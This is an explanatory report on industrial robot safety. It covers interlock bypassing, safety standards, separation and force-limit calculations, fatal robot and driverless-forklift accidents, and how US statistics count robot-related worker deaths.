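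The same caution applies to a broader allegation by White (2026), the site's labour editor, in *One year since the death of Stellantis worker Ronald Adams Sr*. He wrote that workers had described "cheater keys" circulating in the plant, which made safety gates register as closed. After the death, he wrote, managers demanded the keys back and put out popcorn tins to collect them. Workers also told the campaign's inquiry that after the company moved the gantry within the plant, nobody updated the signs showing where to lock out the machines. If that is true, a worker who followed the signs could have left the gantry live.

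Fives Cinetic, which the lawsuit names as the machine's supplier, responded that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had used "safe work procedures". This is compatible with much of what the widow alleges about the plant, but it doesn't settle whether the machine should have been harder to bypass or should have stayed still in test mode. Stellantis asked the court to dismiss the case earlier in 2026, but the judge refused, Novosti reported in August 2026. The refusal lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

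The Michigan Occupational Safety and Health Administration (MIOSHA) has published no findings. A spokesperson said in July 2026 that the "case remains open", according to the World Socialist Web Site's *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026), and Novosti described the investigation as still under way a month later. Earlier in the year, MIOSHA said that it sometimes has to take legal or administrative steps to obtain information. The statement describes fatality investigations in general, though White reads it as an admission that Stellantis or the autoworkers' union had refused to cooperate.

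The bypass and the test-mode fault could both have contributed. A key that made a gate read as closed would have removed the stop signal, and the fault could then have allowed the machine to move in test mode. Neither account identifies the signal that started the arm moving. Locking out the gantry as well as the washer should have prevented the movement in either case.

### Why people bypass safeguards

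The work itself often gives workers a reason to bypass safety devices. Hackaday attributes the habit to "human nature", which persists despite endless briefings, but that doesn't explain why workers bypass some gates and leave others alone.

The most obvious reason to bypass a safeguard is to save time. Suppose a part jams ten times in a shift, each jam takes a minute to clear, and shutting down, locking out and restarting takes ten minutes. Full lockout every time would add an hour and forty minutes of downtime to ten minutes of actual work. If opening a single gate stops the whole line, even more production is lost, and a supervisor may want a shortcut as much as the worker does. The bypass also seems safe to the people using it, because the robot usually does what they expect.

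Some faults appear only at full speed. A gripper may hold a part firmly at 250 millimetres per second but drop it at full speed, so a technician who follows the rules in manual mode never sees the part fall. Bypassing the gate interlock lets the technician stand beside the robot while it runs in automatic mode. A window in the fence or a camera inside the cell would let them watch from outside, but the cell's designer has to have planned for this.

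Poor access for maintenance gives workers a constant reason to take shortcuts. If the only gate is on the far side of a long line, people will look for a gap nearer the fault. Adding another interlocked gate there, or moving the parts that need attention outside the fence, removes that reason. If the spare keys are taken away without either change, workers still have jams to clear but fewer ways to reach them, and they may climb the fence instead.

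A bypass can stay in place after the job that prompted it is finished. If a mechanic leaves a spare actuator in a gate switch at the end of a shift, the next person to open the gate may not know that it no longer stops the robot. In the Dundee case, nobody has shown that Adams used the key. If somebody else did, Adams may have been relying on a safeguard that was no longer working.

### What the new standards and EU rules change

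The main international standard for robot safety, ISO 10218, came out in new editions of both its parts in 2025. The United States has adopted them as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. A3 is the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade association. Its president said that it developed R15.06 in the early 1980s as the first industrial robot safety standard, according to WorkersCompensation.com's *OSHA Alliance Provides Important Workplace Safety Updates for Technical Guide* (2022).

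The new editions state more explicitly which safety functions a robot and its cell need and how reliable each must be. This matters for a gate or scanner whose stop signal could fail unnoticed. The new editions also replace the term "safety-rated monitored stop" with "monitored standstill", which makes it clearer that the motors may still have power. The part on complete cells now covers stations where workers load and unload workpieces by hand, which are among the places where a person can get past the fence. Both parts add cybersecurity requirements for cases where an intrusion could affect safety, for example by changing a speed limit or switching off a protective stop.

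These changes address weak design more than bypassing, because even a reliable safety circuit accepts the signal from a spare actuator. Under a separate standard, ISO 14119, designers should consider why someone would want to defeat an interlock switch and make that harder, for example by hiding the switch or pairing it with a coded actuator so that an ordinary spare doesn't work. The two ISO parts address manufacturers and integrators, and largely leave out the employer's conduct, including whether it hands out keys and allows time for lockout. A3 planned a third part of R15.06 for the firms that use robot cells. New editions do little for the many older cells already in service unless an employer rebuilds or upgrades them.

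The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps a rule that applies directly to the reset problem. From each control position, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, early enough for people to get out or stop it.

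The regulation adds protection against tampering with safety-related software. Machines must collect evidence of changes to that software, authorized or not. This could help investigators reconstruct an electronic bypass, though a spare tongue in a gate switch may leave no trace in the software. A firm takes on the manufacturer's duties for a machine if it alters the machine in a way the manufacturer hadn't planned and the change creates a hazard that requires new safeguards. This could apply to an employer that moves a gantry or adds a robot to an old line, and the employer would then have to reassess the risks before anyone uses the machine.

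## Robots that are meant to detect people

Without a fence, people may be within reach of a moving arm for a whole shift. There is no gate to bypass, but their safety depends on a sensor detecting them every time, or on any contact being too weak to injure them.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists the four ways of sharing a space with a robot described in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. The robot can stand still under power while someone is near, or move only while a person guides it by hand. Under speed and separation monitoring, it moves by itself but must stop before anyone can touch it. Under power and force limiting, it may touch people, but only gently. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates most of the specification.

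### Speed and separation monitoring

The light-curtain formula in the previous section measures from a fixed danger point. Here the robot may be moving towards the person, so its own travel counts too. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calls the result the protective separation distance, the shortest distance the rules permit between a person and any dangerous moving part:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

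- Sh is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops.
- Sr is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake.
- Ss is how far it travels while braking.
- C is the allowance for reach, as in the light-curtain formula.
- Zd and Zr allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose the arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second. The sensor and controller together take 0.1 seconds to react. The arm then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second, so it stops after another 0.4 seconds. The person walks at the standard 1.6 metres per second, and a scanner near the floor detects their shins.

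| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's travel while braking | 1² ÷ (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 |
| Reach | Assumed for a floor scanner | 1.00 |
| Error in the person's position | Assumed | 0.10 |
| Error in the robot's position | About 0.1 mm | 0.00 |
| **Total** | | **2.20** |

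The robot has to start braking when the person is 2.2 metres away. Half of that distance comes from the allowances for reach and measurement error, which faster braking would not reduce. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives 0.1 millimetres as a typical error for the robot's position and treats it as negligible. The person's position is much less certain, because it depends on the scanner's resolution and on how well the software aligns and simplifies the scanner's point cloud.

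A slower robot needs less room, so many systems slow the arm in steps or continuously as someone approaches. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns the equation round to find the highest speed that a given distance permits:

v = √(vh² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − vh

Here vh is the person's speed, a is the robot's braking rate, T is its reaction time and S is the actual distance. C now stands for all the allowances together, which total 1.1 metres in the example. The arm may move at 0.3 metres per second when it is 1.5 metres from the person, but it must be still at 1.26 metres.

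Published examples often give much shorter distances. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 metres for the UR10e, an arm sold for work beside people. That figure leaves out both reach and the error in the person's position. It also assumes that the arm can stop from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres. An arm braking evenly from that speed in that time would travel 25 centimetres, and a stop in 5 centimetres fits a speed of about 1 metre per second. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 metres for the smaller UR3 arm moving at half a metre per second.

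The robot usually relies on other equipment to detect people. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes external observer systems that the integrator builds into the cell. If a stack of boxes blocks a scanner's view of someone, the system can't measure the distance to that person, and it lets the arm speed up if it treats the lack of a detection as an empty area.

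### Power and force limiting

A force-limited robot can rely on contact to detect a person. When joint sensors or measurements of motor current show that something is resisting the arm's movement, the controller stops the arm. Designers also limit the arm's speed, because the controller cannot react until after the first moment of a collision.

The 2016 specification sets a force limit for each region of the body. It distinguishes between a person the arm pins against a surface and a person who can recoil after a brief blow.

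| Body region | Pinned | Brief blow |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No allowance |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No allowance |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

A steady force of 140 newtons is about the weight of 14 kilograms. Designers are supposed to prevent blows to the head altogether, which is hard where people bend over their work.

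To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a mass behind a spring:

v = F ÷ √(μ × k)

The speed limit is F ÷ √(μk), where F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body region, and μ combines the masses of the robot and the body part as m₁ × m₂ ÷ (m₁ + m₂). For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the moving parts of the arm and its load have an effective mass of 10 kilograms, μ is 8 kilograms. With a permitted force of 280 newtons, the limit is 280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second. This calculation assumes that the chest can move away. If there is a post behind it, the lower force limit for a pinned person applies.

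The specification limits pressure as well as force, because the same force does more damage on a smaller area. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person reported the onset of pain. The specification set its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of those readings and took its force limits largely from earlier literature.

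At the 75th-percentile pressure, three quarters of the subjects had already reported pain, so the 75th percentile is a less cautious choice than it may sound. The limits are meant to prevent injury, but some people will find a permitted contact painful.

Later experiments have not settled where the limits should be. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, 37 people indicated when impacts began to hurt, using two contact surfaces and two places on the body. The thresholds differed considerably from those in other studies, which the paper attributes to different contact conditions. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the specification's limits and reached the maximum people could bear above them. Very few of the subjects who went to that maximum had even minor bruises. These results suggest that the limits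 leave some margin before injury, at least for healthy volunteers and blunt probes.

A force-limited arm can still carry a dangerous tool. Pressing on the breastbone with 140 newtons through a square pad 14 millimetres wide produces about 71 newtons per square centimetre, below the limit of 120 for a pinned person. The same force produces about 286 through a 7-millimetre pad, and would produce 14,000 through a screwdriver tip of 1 square millimetre. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on volunteers with pads of different sizes, including these two, to help develop a dummy that can measure how painful a robot's contact would be. The dummy would be useful for checking a finished installation, because the manufacturer of an arm can't know what will be attached to it.

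A force sensor in a robot's arm does not remove the danger from blades, hot parts or heavy workpieces. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 therefore refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots. If an integrator fits a knife to a force-limited arm, the robot may need a safety fence again.

### A forklift that resumed when the way was clear

On 9 December 2015, a driverless forklift crushed a 45-year-old dock coordinator in the warehouse of a bottled-water plant in Washington State. The company used several of these vehicles to move pallets. They navigated with lasers and reflectors and had safety sensors to detect people or objects in their path. According to the Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks. When a strip hung into a sensor's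 field, the vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm.

An alarm went off while the coordinator was working in the warehouse. Soon after, a coworker heard noises over the radio, looked in and saw him slumped over a vehicle. The vehicle started moving again, and the coworker ran over and pressed the emergency stop. The coordinator had severe injuries to his chest and jaw and died in hospital.

Nobody seems to have seen the forks come down. The investigators believe that he was bending or kneeling under the raised forks to pull out a strip of plastic, and that this happened:

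1. The plastic entered the sensor's field, and the vehicle stopped with its forks raised.
2. The man reached under the forks from a place outside that field.
3. He removed the plastic. The sensor's field was now clear, although he was still under the forks.
4. The vehicle resumed its task and lowered them, crushing him against a wheel cover.

The sensor detected the plastic correctly. It covered the vehicle's path but not the space under the forks, and the program let the vehicle continue when the sensor's field was empty. In the photobeam accident described earlier, the machine also continued once a sensor cleared, but this sensor was partly meant to protect people.

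The manufacturer's manual told workers to press the emergency stop before removing anything. Doing so would have kept the vehicle still until someone reset it. Each side of the vehicle had a stop button and a rope pull, so the controls were probably not hard to reach. Stickers on the vehicle warned people not to stand under the forks, and state rules require employers to keep workers out from under them.

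After the death, the company trained employees to use the emergency stop before clearing a vehicle's path and had them remove the plastic with a long-handled cutting tool, according to a slide version of the investigators' account. The investigators recommended adding the manufacturer's safety requirements to the company's written procedures, which suggests that the company may have done little to pass on the instruction in the manual.

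The cutting tool is the better of the two measures, since it keeps people out from under the forks even when they forget the emergency stop. Changing the control logic to require a separate command before the vehicle lowers raised forks would have helped more. The vehicle could still resume driving by itself, which is convenient in a warehouse where people cross its path all day. The investigators didn't recommend this change, and they described their data as preliminary.

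### The man and the box in Goseong

At about 7:45 p.m. on 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man in his forties at a bell pepper sorting centre in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs robots and had come to check whether the robot's sensor was working. The robot, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, caught him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

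Newspapers around the world reported that the robot had mistaken the man for a box. The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot* (2023) and the Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* (Sarkar, 2023) both stated this as fact in their headlines. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving artificial intelligence, includes the Telegraph report.

The newspapers got this explanation from police, but their headlines left out the uncertainty. On 8 November, the day after the death, Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that police believed the sensor had recognised the man as a box and that the gripper had then lifted him. The Korea Times (2023), relaying the Yonhap news agency, also attributed the explanation to police and reported that the robot "appears to have malfunctioned".

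A day later, police gave the Associated Press a different account, reported in The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). Kang Jin-gi, the head of investigations at the local station, said that the machine had no advanced artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Another police official, who was unnamed, said security video indicated that the man had walked up to the robot holding a box, which had probably triggered it. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," the official said.

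The misrecognition was an early police theory, which a police official rejected within two days of the death. Neither version was a finding, and police were still investigating both defects and human error, though they thought human error more likely. The press reports contain no conclusion from the labour ministry, and it is unclear how the investigation ended.

The second account is more convincing because it rests on video and is consistent with how a simple machine would behave. If the sensor responded to the box in the man's hands, it worked as intended, and the arm then moved to collect the box while he was still holding it.

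The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to. Many box sensors give the same signal for a box, a man or a man with a box. The operator at the Australian fertiliser factory had set off a palletiser in much the same way, by triggering a light sensor. In both accounts, the robot responded to something it was supposed to pick up rather than to an obstacle it had to clear away.

"Human error" doesn't explain much here, because a technician testing a box sensor has good reason to bring a box to it. Investigators would ask why the arm could move at a dangerous speed while he did so, and whether anything in the cell could have detected him. The news reports don't mention a fence, a scanner or the mode the robot was in.

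A robot can confuse a person with an object in the stricter sense only if its software distinguishes between them, as it does in some newer systems. The deep-learning framework mentioned earlier uses neural networks to find people in the workspace and sets the robot's speed accordingly. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* considers workspaces that people, other robots and driverless vehicles all enter. Treating a vehicle less cautiously than a person saves time, but a person whom the software mistakes for a vehicle is then less protected. Someone crouching or half hidden behind a carton may be harder to classify than someone standing in the open. A plain scanner avoids that error because it stops the robot for anything, but it also causes more stoppages.

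### Robots that fall over without power

Mobile robots and humanoids move to where people are, so people can be hurt without entering a robot cell. A driverless truck can brake and stand still without power, but cutting the power to a walking humanoid is itself dangerous because the robot falls over.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, examined this problem at Siemens, which makes industrial safety controllers. They set up a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, in a 3 by 1.5 metre space, where it carried a one-inch cube between two stations. A conveyor closed off most of the space, and a light curtain covered the open side. When someone broke the beams, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop walking and keep its balance while standing still. The robot was also supposed to stand still if it lost the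 connection, and somebody had to reset the system before it could move again.

The last step was the difficult one. Engineers can estimate how often a light curtain or safety controller will fail dangerously. The paper uses a conventional Siemens emergency stop for comparison. The parts that detect the danger and process the signal have a combined rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 170 million hours. Two switches then cut the power, and engineers can calculate their reliability too.

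The humanoid had no such switches. Its onboard computer, which had no safety rating, had to receive the command, and its balancing software then had to keep it upright, perhaps halfway through a step. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for this process. The researchers said they were not claiming that the whole system was safe. They also left the robot's laser-based obstacle detection out of the safety case because nobody had established how reliable it was.

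The obvious interim solution is to keep people further away, with enough room for the robot to fall as well as walk. But this removes much of the reason for buying a robot that can work in spaces built for people. Ding and colleagues found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids as of August 2026. ISO has been developing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright.

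There is little evidence about injuries from these newer machines. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, wrote that the number and details of such injuries were not well documented, and they relied on individual cases. Besides the forklift death, they described two injuries from remote-controlled demolition robots. In one, the operator bumped the controller on his waist against the machine, which moved and pinned him to a wall. In the other, a machine shifted forward and one of its stabilising legs came down on the operator's foot. They suggested using radio tags that warn when a worker is too close, and keeping people out of the danger zone until someone has stopped the machine or cut its power. The studies by Lucas and by Ding, both from 2026, concern pain and system design, so they don't measure how often people get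 hurt at work.

### Learned controllers

A learned policy is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers train it on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error, often in simulation. Unlike a conventional program, it has no list of positions that a technician can check one by one, and a change in lighting or a carton in an unfamiliar place may cause a movement that nobody saw in testing.

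A separate safety system can limit this danger without predicting what the network will do. It can stop the arm when someone comes too close, or cap the speed that the network can command. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that use cautious assumptions to calculate everywhere the robot and a person could reach. The robot keeps moving only if it can stop before the two meet. In principle this can work with a person about 0.2 metres away, but it needs continuous measurements of the person's posture. The safety of a learned policy is therefore still limited by the quality of the system's information about people.

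The method also assumes that stopping is safe, which isn't always true of a humanoid. Ding and colleagues cite one attempted solution, which trains a second network to predict whether the robot can still stop safely and to intervene before it no longer can. The network's prediction is a probability, which they don't consider enough for certification.

NIOSH set up a robotics research centre in 2017 and lists future robots with advanced artificial intelligence among its priorities. None of the investigations described so far traced a death to a learned controller. The machines appear to have followed ordinary programs, and in Goseong the police expressly ruled out advanced artificial intelligence. These findings are weak evidence about the safety of learned controllers, which have worked near people for far less time than conventional ones. The injury records that Schoonover and colleagues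 described also lacked detail on how robot accidents happened, so a death caused by a learned controller might not be recognisable in them.

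## Which deaths count as robot-related, and what the counts show

A count of robot-related deaths depends on how each death was described and how those descriptions were later searched. In the United States, the fullest count starts from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries (CFOI), which the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics runs with the states and the District of Columbia. According to the bureau, several groups of safety experts endorsed CFOI in 1994 and 1995 as the official count of work deaths. CFOI thoroughly establishes whether a death was work-related, but deaths involving robots are harder to find because CFOI had no code specifically for robots in its first three decades.

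### From documents to codes

CFOI staff begin with the available documents about a death, such as the death certificate, the medical examiner's report, news stories and the findings of state or federal investigators. They usually want at least two documents to confirm that the death was work-related, though one is enough if the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the state agree that it is sufficient. If important facts are missing, staff can send a questionnaire. For 2023, they reviewed more than 26,700 documents, according to the Bureau, or about five for each of the 5,283 deaths that year.

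Staff use these documents to write a short narrative of what happened. They leave out brand names and other proprietary information, so if the documents identify a robot only by its maker and model, the narrative may not include the word "robot". Narratives were also short in the early years, and the Bureau greatly expanded the space for them in 2011.

Coders then assign numeric codes to the narrative using the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS). The event code describes what happened, such as a fall or getting caught in machinery. The source code identifies the object that caused the harm, and a secondary source code can identify something else that contributed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that it used version 2.01 for deaths from 2011 to 2022 and has used version 3.01 since, with a break in the statistics at each change.

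The rules for choosing the source of an injury affect which deaths are attributed to robots. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Source and Secondary Source of Injury or Illness* (2012), part of the version 2.01 manual, coders normally name a whole machine rather than the part that hit the worker. If a worker was caught between a moving object and a fixed one, and it is unclear which caused the injury, coders name the moving one. After a fall from a height, they name whatever the worker fell from. If a technician falls off a robot while servicing it, the source is therefore the robot, but if the technician falls off a ladder beside the robot, the source is the ladder.

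### One death, coded twice

In the March 2018 death described earlier, a robot struck an employee who was watching a test run and pushed the employee's head onto a jig, where a probe pierced the skull. Version 2.01 was in force at the time. The following coding is an illustration, not the Bureau's own.

The event best fits "caught in or compressed by equipment or objects" (code 64), because the employee died from having their head pressed onto the jig. "Struck by object or equipment" (62) could also apply, since the robot struck the employee. Within group 64, code 6411 covers people caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning, and 6419 covers people caught in running machinery in ways that have no code of their own. The employee was checking a repair, so 6411 seems right if the coder counts a test run as maintenance.

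The source is harder to code. Under the rule for contact with objects, the coder names whatever directly injured the worker, which was arguably the jig, because its probe went through the skull. The robot would then be the secondary source because it brought about the contact. If the narrative mentioned only that the robot had crushed the employee's head against a jig, the coder couldn't tell which object did the damage and would choose the robot because it was moving. The choice of main source may therefore depend on whether the narrative mentions the probe.

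Even a coder who chose the robot would have to file it under another kind of machine. The right code depends on the robot's job. One candidate is 392, which covers product assembly machinery that has no code of its own.

Version 3 keeps most of the broad event groups but changes the purpose of some fields. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses the secondary source field to record contributing factors, including safety measures that failed.

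| Field | Version 2.01 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning (6411) | Contact, with more emphasis on whether the machine was in normal operation, under maintenance or malfunctioning |
| Source | The robot, under a code for another type of machine, or the jig | The robot or the jig, whichever most directly harmed the employee |
| Secondary source | Whichever of the two is not the source | A contributing factor, such as a failed engineering control, a safety practice or a machine part |

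The new distinction between normal operation and maintenance doesn't make this death much easier to code, because the robot was running its ordinary cycle as part of a repair. The new secondary source is more useful, because a coder could use it to record that the employer's procedure for watching a test had failed to protect the employee. But if the coder had already chosen the jig as the source, that could leave less room to record the robot.

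### The 41 deaths

Because there was no code for robots, Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched the narratives in restricted CFOI files for words such as "robot", "cobot", "autonomous", "driverless", "laser guided" and "exoskeleton". He also searched for "lifting arm" together with machines that robots often serve, such as palletisers and injection moulding machines. He then read each match to check that a robot had been involved.

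He counted a death if a robot was involved, even if the robot did not directly cause the death. This included cases where a robot arm knocked someone into another machine that killed them, and fatal falls from a height during maintenance on a robot. He excluded deaths where the narrative mentioned robots only as part of the person's usual job and the accident had nothing to do with one.

The search produced 41 deaths in the 26 years from 1992 to 2017, 36 of them with the word "robot" in the narrative.

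| What Layne found | Deaths | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was stationary | 34 | 83% |
| The robot hit the worker while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| The death was in manufacturing | 32 | 78% |
| The employer had more than 100 employees | 29 | 71% |
| The narrative mentions maintenance of the robot | 24 | 59% |
| The narrative mentions a robot arm | 19 | 46% |
| The narrative mentions a robot cell, cage or curtain | 10 | 24% |

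Thirty-five of the 41 dead were men. Ohio and Michigan had six deaths each, which Layne attributes largely to their car industries. Makers of vehicles and other transportation equipment accounted for 12 deaths. Robots serving die-casting and injection moulding machines were the most common type, with six deaths, followed by forklifts and welding robots with four each.

Seven of the 41 deaths involved mobile machines. Layne's definition of a robot includes driverless forklifts, but ISO's may not, because it requires a manipulator. For fixed industrial robots alone, the starting figure is 34 deaths.

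Coders, or Layne for the older cases, gave 11 deaths the code for getting caught in machinery during maintenance or cleaning. When Layne read the narratives, he found that maintenance played a part in 24 deaths. The two figures are compatible because the code excludes people who die during maintenance by being struck or falling. But anyone who relied on that code alone would have missed more than half of the deaths involving maintenance.

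The sources were just as scattered, with nine deaths under miscellaneous assembly machinery, six under moulding and similar machinery, seven under vehicles, and the rest under other headings. Those headings also include many machines that aren't robots, so adding up the deaths under them would not have produced a count of robot deaths either.

### Why 41 is probably too low

Layne thinks he missed some deaths. He had no settled definition of a robot, and some narratives may have been too brief to mention one. He suggests that searching for words such as "manipulator", "effector" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot) might have turned up more cases.

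CFOI itself is less likely to have missed these deaths. Layne cites a Michigan study that compared death certificates with a system that, like CFOI, used several sources. The certificates were highly reliable in identifying deaths in manufacturing and deaths involving machinery as work-related. Most robot deaths are of this kind, so they were probably in CFOI but hard to recognise as robot-related.

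Whether a death is counted can depend on how the narrative names the machine. The 2015 death under a driverless forklift in Washington State fits the search well, because the manufacturer called the vehicle "laser guided". The Minnesota palletiser that came down on a worker after he cleared its sensor might not have matched, since Layne searched for palletisers only together with "lifting arm", and that machine had a lift but no robot arm. Leaving it out is defensible in a count of robot-related deaths, but the count then omits people killed when other automatic machines restarted in the same way.

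The number of deaths hardly changed over the period. Layne found 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the last 13. The share of narratives mentioning maintenance rose from 42% to 73%, but this may be mostly because the narratives became more detailed. Only 53% of the earlier ones gave the type of robot, compared with 91% of the later ones. Layne therefore treats his figures for maintenance and robot type as minimums.

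### Sixty-one deaths or forty-one

When NIOSH announced its robotics research centre in October 2017, it said its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, as reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne's later study found 20 fewer deaths, although it covers two more years. The announcement doesn't explain how the researchers identified the 61 deaths, and Layne's paper doesn't mention the figure.

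The 61 may have come from a keyword search whose results had not yet been checked case by case, or had been checked against a looser definition. In a later study of injuries, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 2,399 insurance claims that matched their keywords. Three reviewers read every claim and found that only 1,076, or 45%, involved a robot. The keywords included parts of common words, such as "auto" and "machine", which would bring in many false matches, so the proportion can't be applied to CFOI. Still, it would not be surprising if a review of the CFOI candidates removed a third of them.

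The earlier researchers may also have used more keywords and found real cases that Layne missed. Without their list of deaths, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Layne's 41 is the better figure to cite because he published his keywords and rules, and others can criticise them. Comparing the two figures can't show that deaths fell after 2015, since they cover almost the same years.

### The first death, and a death that wasn't an injury

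Sources disagree even about which American death was the first to count as robot-related. In March 1985, CDC described the death of the Michigan die-casting operator in July 1984 as "the first documented case of a robot-related fatality in the United States". But most later accounts say the first was Robert Williams's death at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, on 25 January 1979. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* lists him as the first person killed by a robot anywhere in the world. Layne, writing for the institute that investigated the 1984 death, also puts the 1979 death first and describes the later one as the first that the FACE programme investigated.

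CDC limited its claim to "information available to NIOSH". The institute may not have known about Williams, or it may have known but not considered the machine a robot. The 1985 report doesn't discuss the case, so there is no direct evidence for the second explanation.

The machine was a borderline case. It belonged to an automated system that fetched parts from storage racks. Layne calls it a robot arm, Guinness calls it a one-ton production-line robot, and other accounts call it an automated storage vehicle. A machine that travels along an aisle, rises to a shelf and reaches in would meet one part of ISO's definition, because it moves in three directions. It is more doubtful that a machine built only to store and fetch parts is "multipurpose". A coder classifying such a death today could face the same problem, because a narrative that called the machine an "automated storage vehicle" would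 contain none of Layne's keywords.

The 1979 death is the earliest known American case if the definition covers storage machines of this kind, but the 1984 death is arguably the earliest if it covers only arms like the one on the die-casting line. Layne's count of 41 includes neither death, because both men died before CFOI began.

Another problem is that a robot can be present at a death it had nothing to do with. A May 2025 copy of OSHA's list of accidents under the keyword "robot" includes a death from natural causes. The keyword helps people find reports but doesn't establish that a robot caused anything, so a count of "deaths caused by robots" based on the list's entries would include at least one that robots did not cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says CFOI excludes deaths from illness unless an injury brought them on, so CFOI would normally leave out such a death.

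### A code for robots that fail

Layne reported in 2023 that the Bureau was exploring separate source codes for robots, which would make keyword searches unnecessary. Version 3 of OIICS, which the Bureau applied to deaths from 2023 onwards, added a code titled "Autonomous or robotic system failure", but lists it under contributing factors, in a group for safety controls and equipment, rather than among the machines.

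How useful the code is depends on what "failure" means. If it means a malfunction, few of the deaths described so far clearly fit. The robot that crushed the mould setter in Michigan in 2001 was fetching the next part on schedule, and the one at the Ottogi plant started because a colleague reset it. The code would then leave out most deaths involving robots that worked as programmed, and so most of the deaths Layne's search was meant to find.

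The code could be read more broadly, because the Bureau redesigned this division to record safety equipment and other measures that "failed to protect" the worker. A coder might decide that the driverless forklift in Washington State failed in this sense because its sensors didn't cover the space under the forks, even though every component worked. Another coder might record the same death under engineering controls or safety practices. The Bureau's summary of the changes gives only the code's title, but the full manual has columns for what each code includes and excludes. Consistent coding will depend on how clearly those columns deal with a working robot.

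The summary also gives little sign that industrial robots now have their own source code. Among the changes to the machinery codes, it lists a new group for "flying and orbiting machinery", to accommodate unmanned aircraft, but no equivalent for robots. It covers only the main changes, though, so it could omit a single detailed code. If robots have no code of their own, a coder would still have to file a robot arm under another type of machine, as in version 2.01.

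Even with a perfect robot code, the Bureau might not publish a count of robot deaths. Layne's study found only about one or two a year, and the Bureau prints a dash where it has no data or the data do not meet its publication criteria. Even with the restricted files, Layne could not report the type of robot in 13 cases because the numbers were too small to disclose. It is unclear whether the Bureau has published any robot figures under the new codes. Layne's study ends in 2017 and the Ohio study in 2020, so neither can show how coders are using them.

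The change of version will also make it harder to extend Layne's series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats 2023 as a break with earlier years, and Layne had to recode his cases from 1992 to 2010 by hand because of the previous break. Anyone continuing his work would do best to search the newer narratives for the same keywords first, then compare the results with the new code to see how many deaths the code misses.

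Version 3 does fix one smaller problem. If a robot knocked somebody off a platform, the older system recorded a fall and could omit the contact that led to it. Version 3 has a separate code for falls to a lower level that result from contact, which should make such cases easier to find.

### Injuries that people survive

Studies of non-fatal injuries cover far more cases. Suresh and colleagues examined 1,076 Ohio claims, which they describe as the largest set of robot-related injury claims to date. About 85% involved medical treatment only, with no more than seven days off work. Six people were permanently unable to work, and one claim was for death benefits.

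The accidents behind the Ohio claims differ from the fatal ones in kind as well as in severity. In Layne's study, 61% of the deaths involved a person being caught or compressed by machinery, compared with only 13% of the Ohio claims. Another 28% of the claims came from people struck by an object, 15% from people who struck against one, and 21% from overexertion and similar strains, such as a sore back from lifting robot parts or loading a machine all day. In almost a fifth of the claims, the robot had no power. A decline in total robot injuries therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fewer workers are at risk of being crushed.

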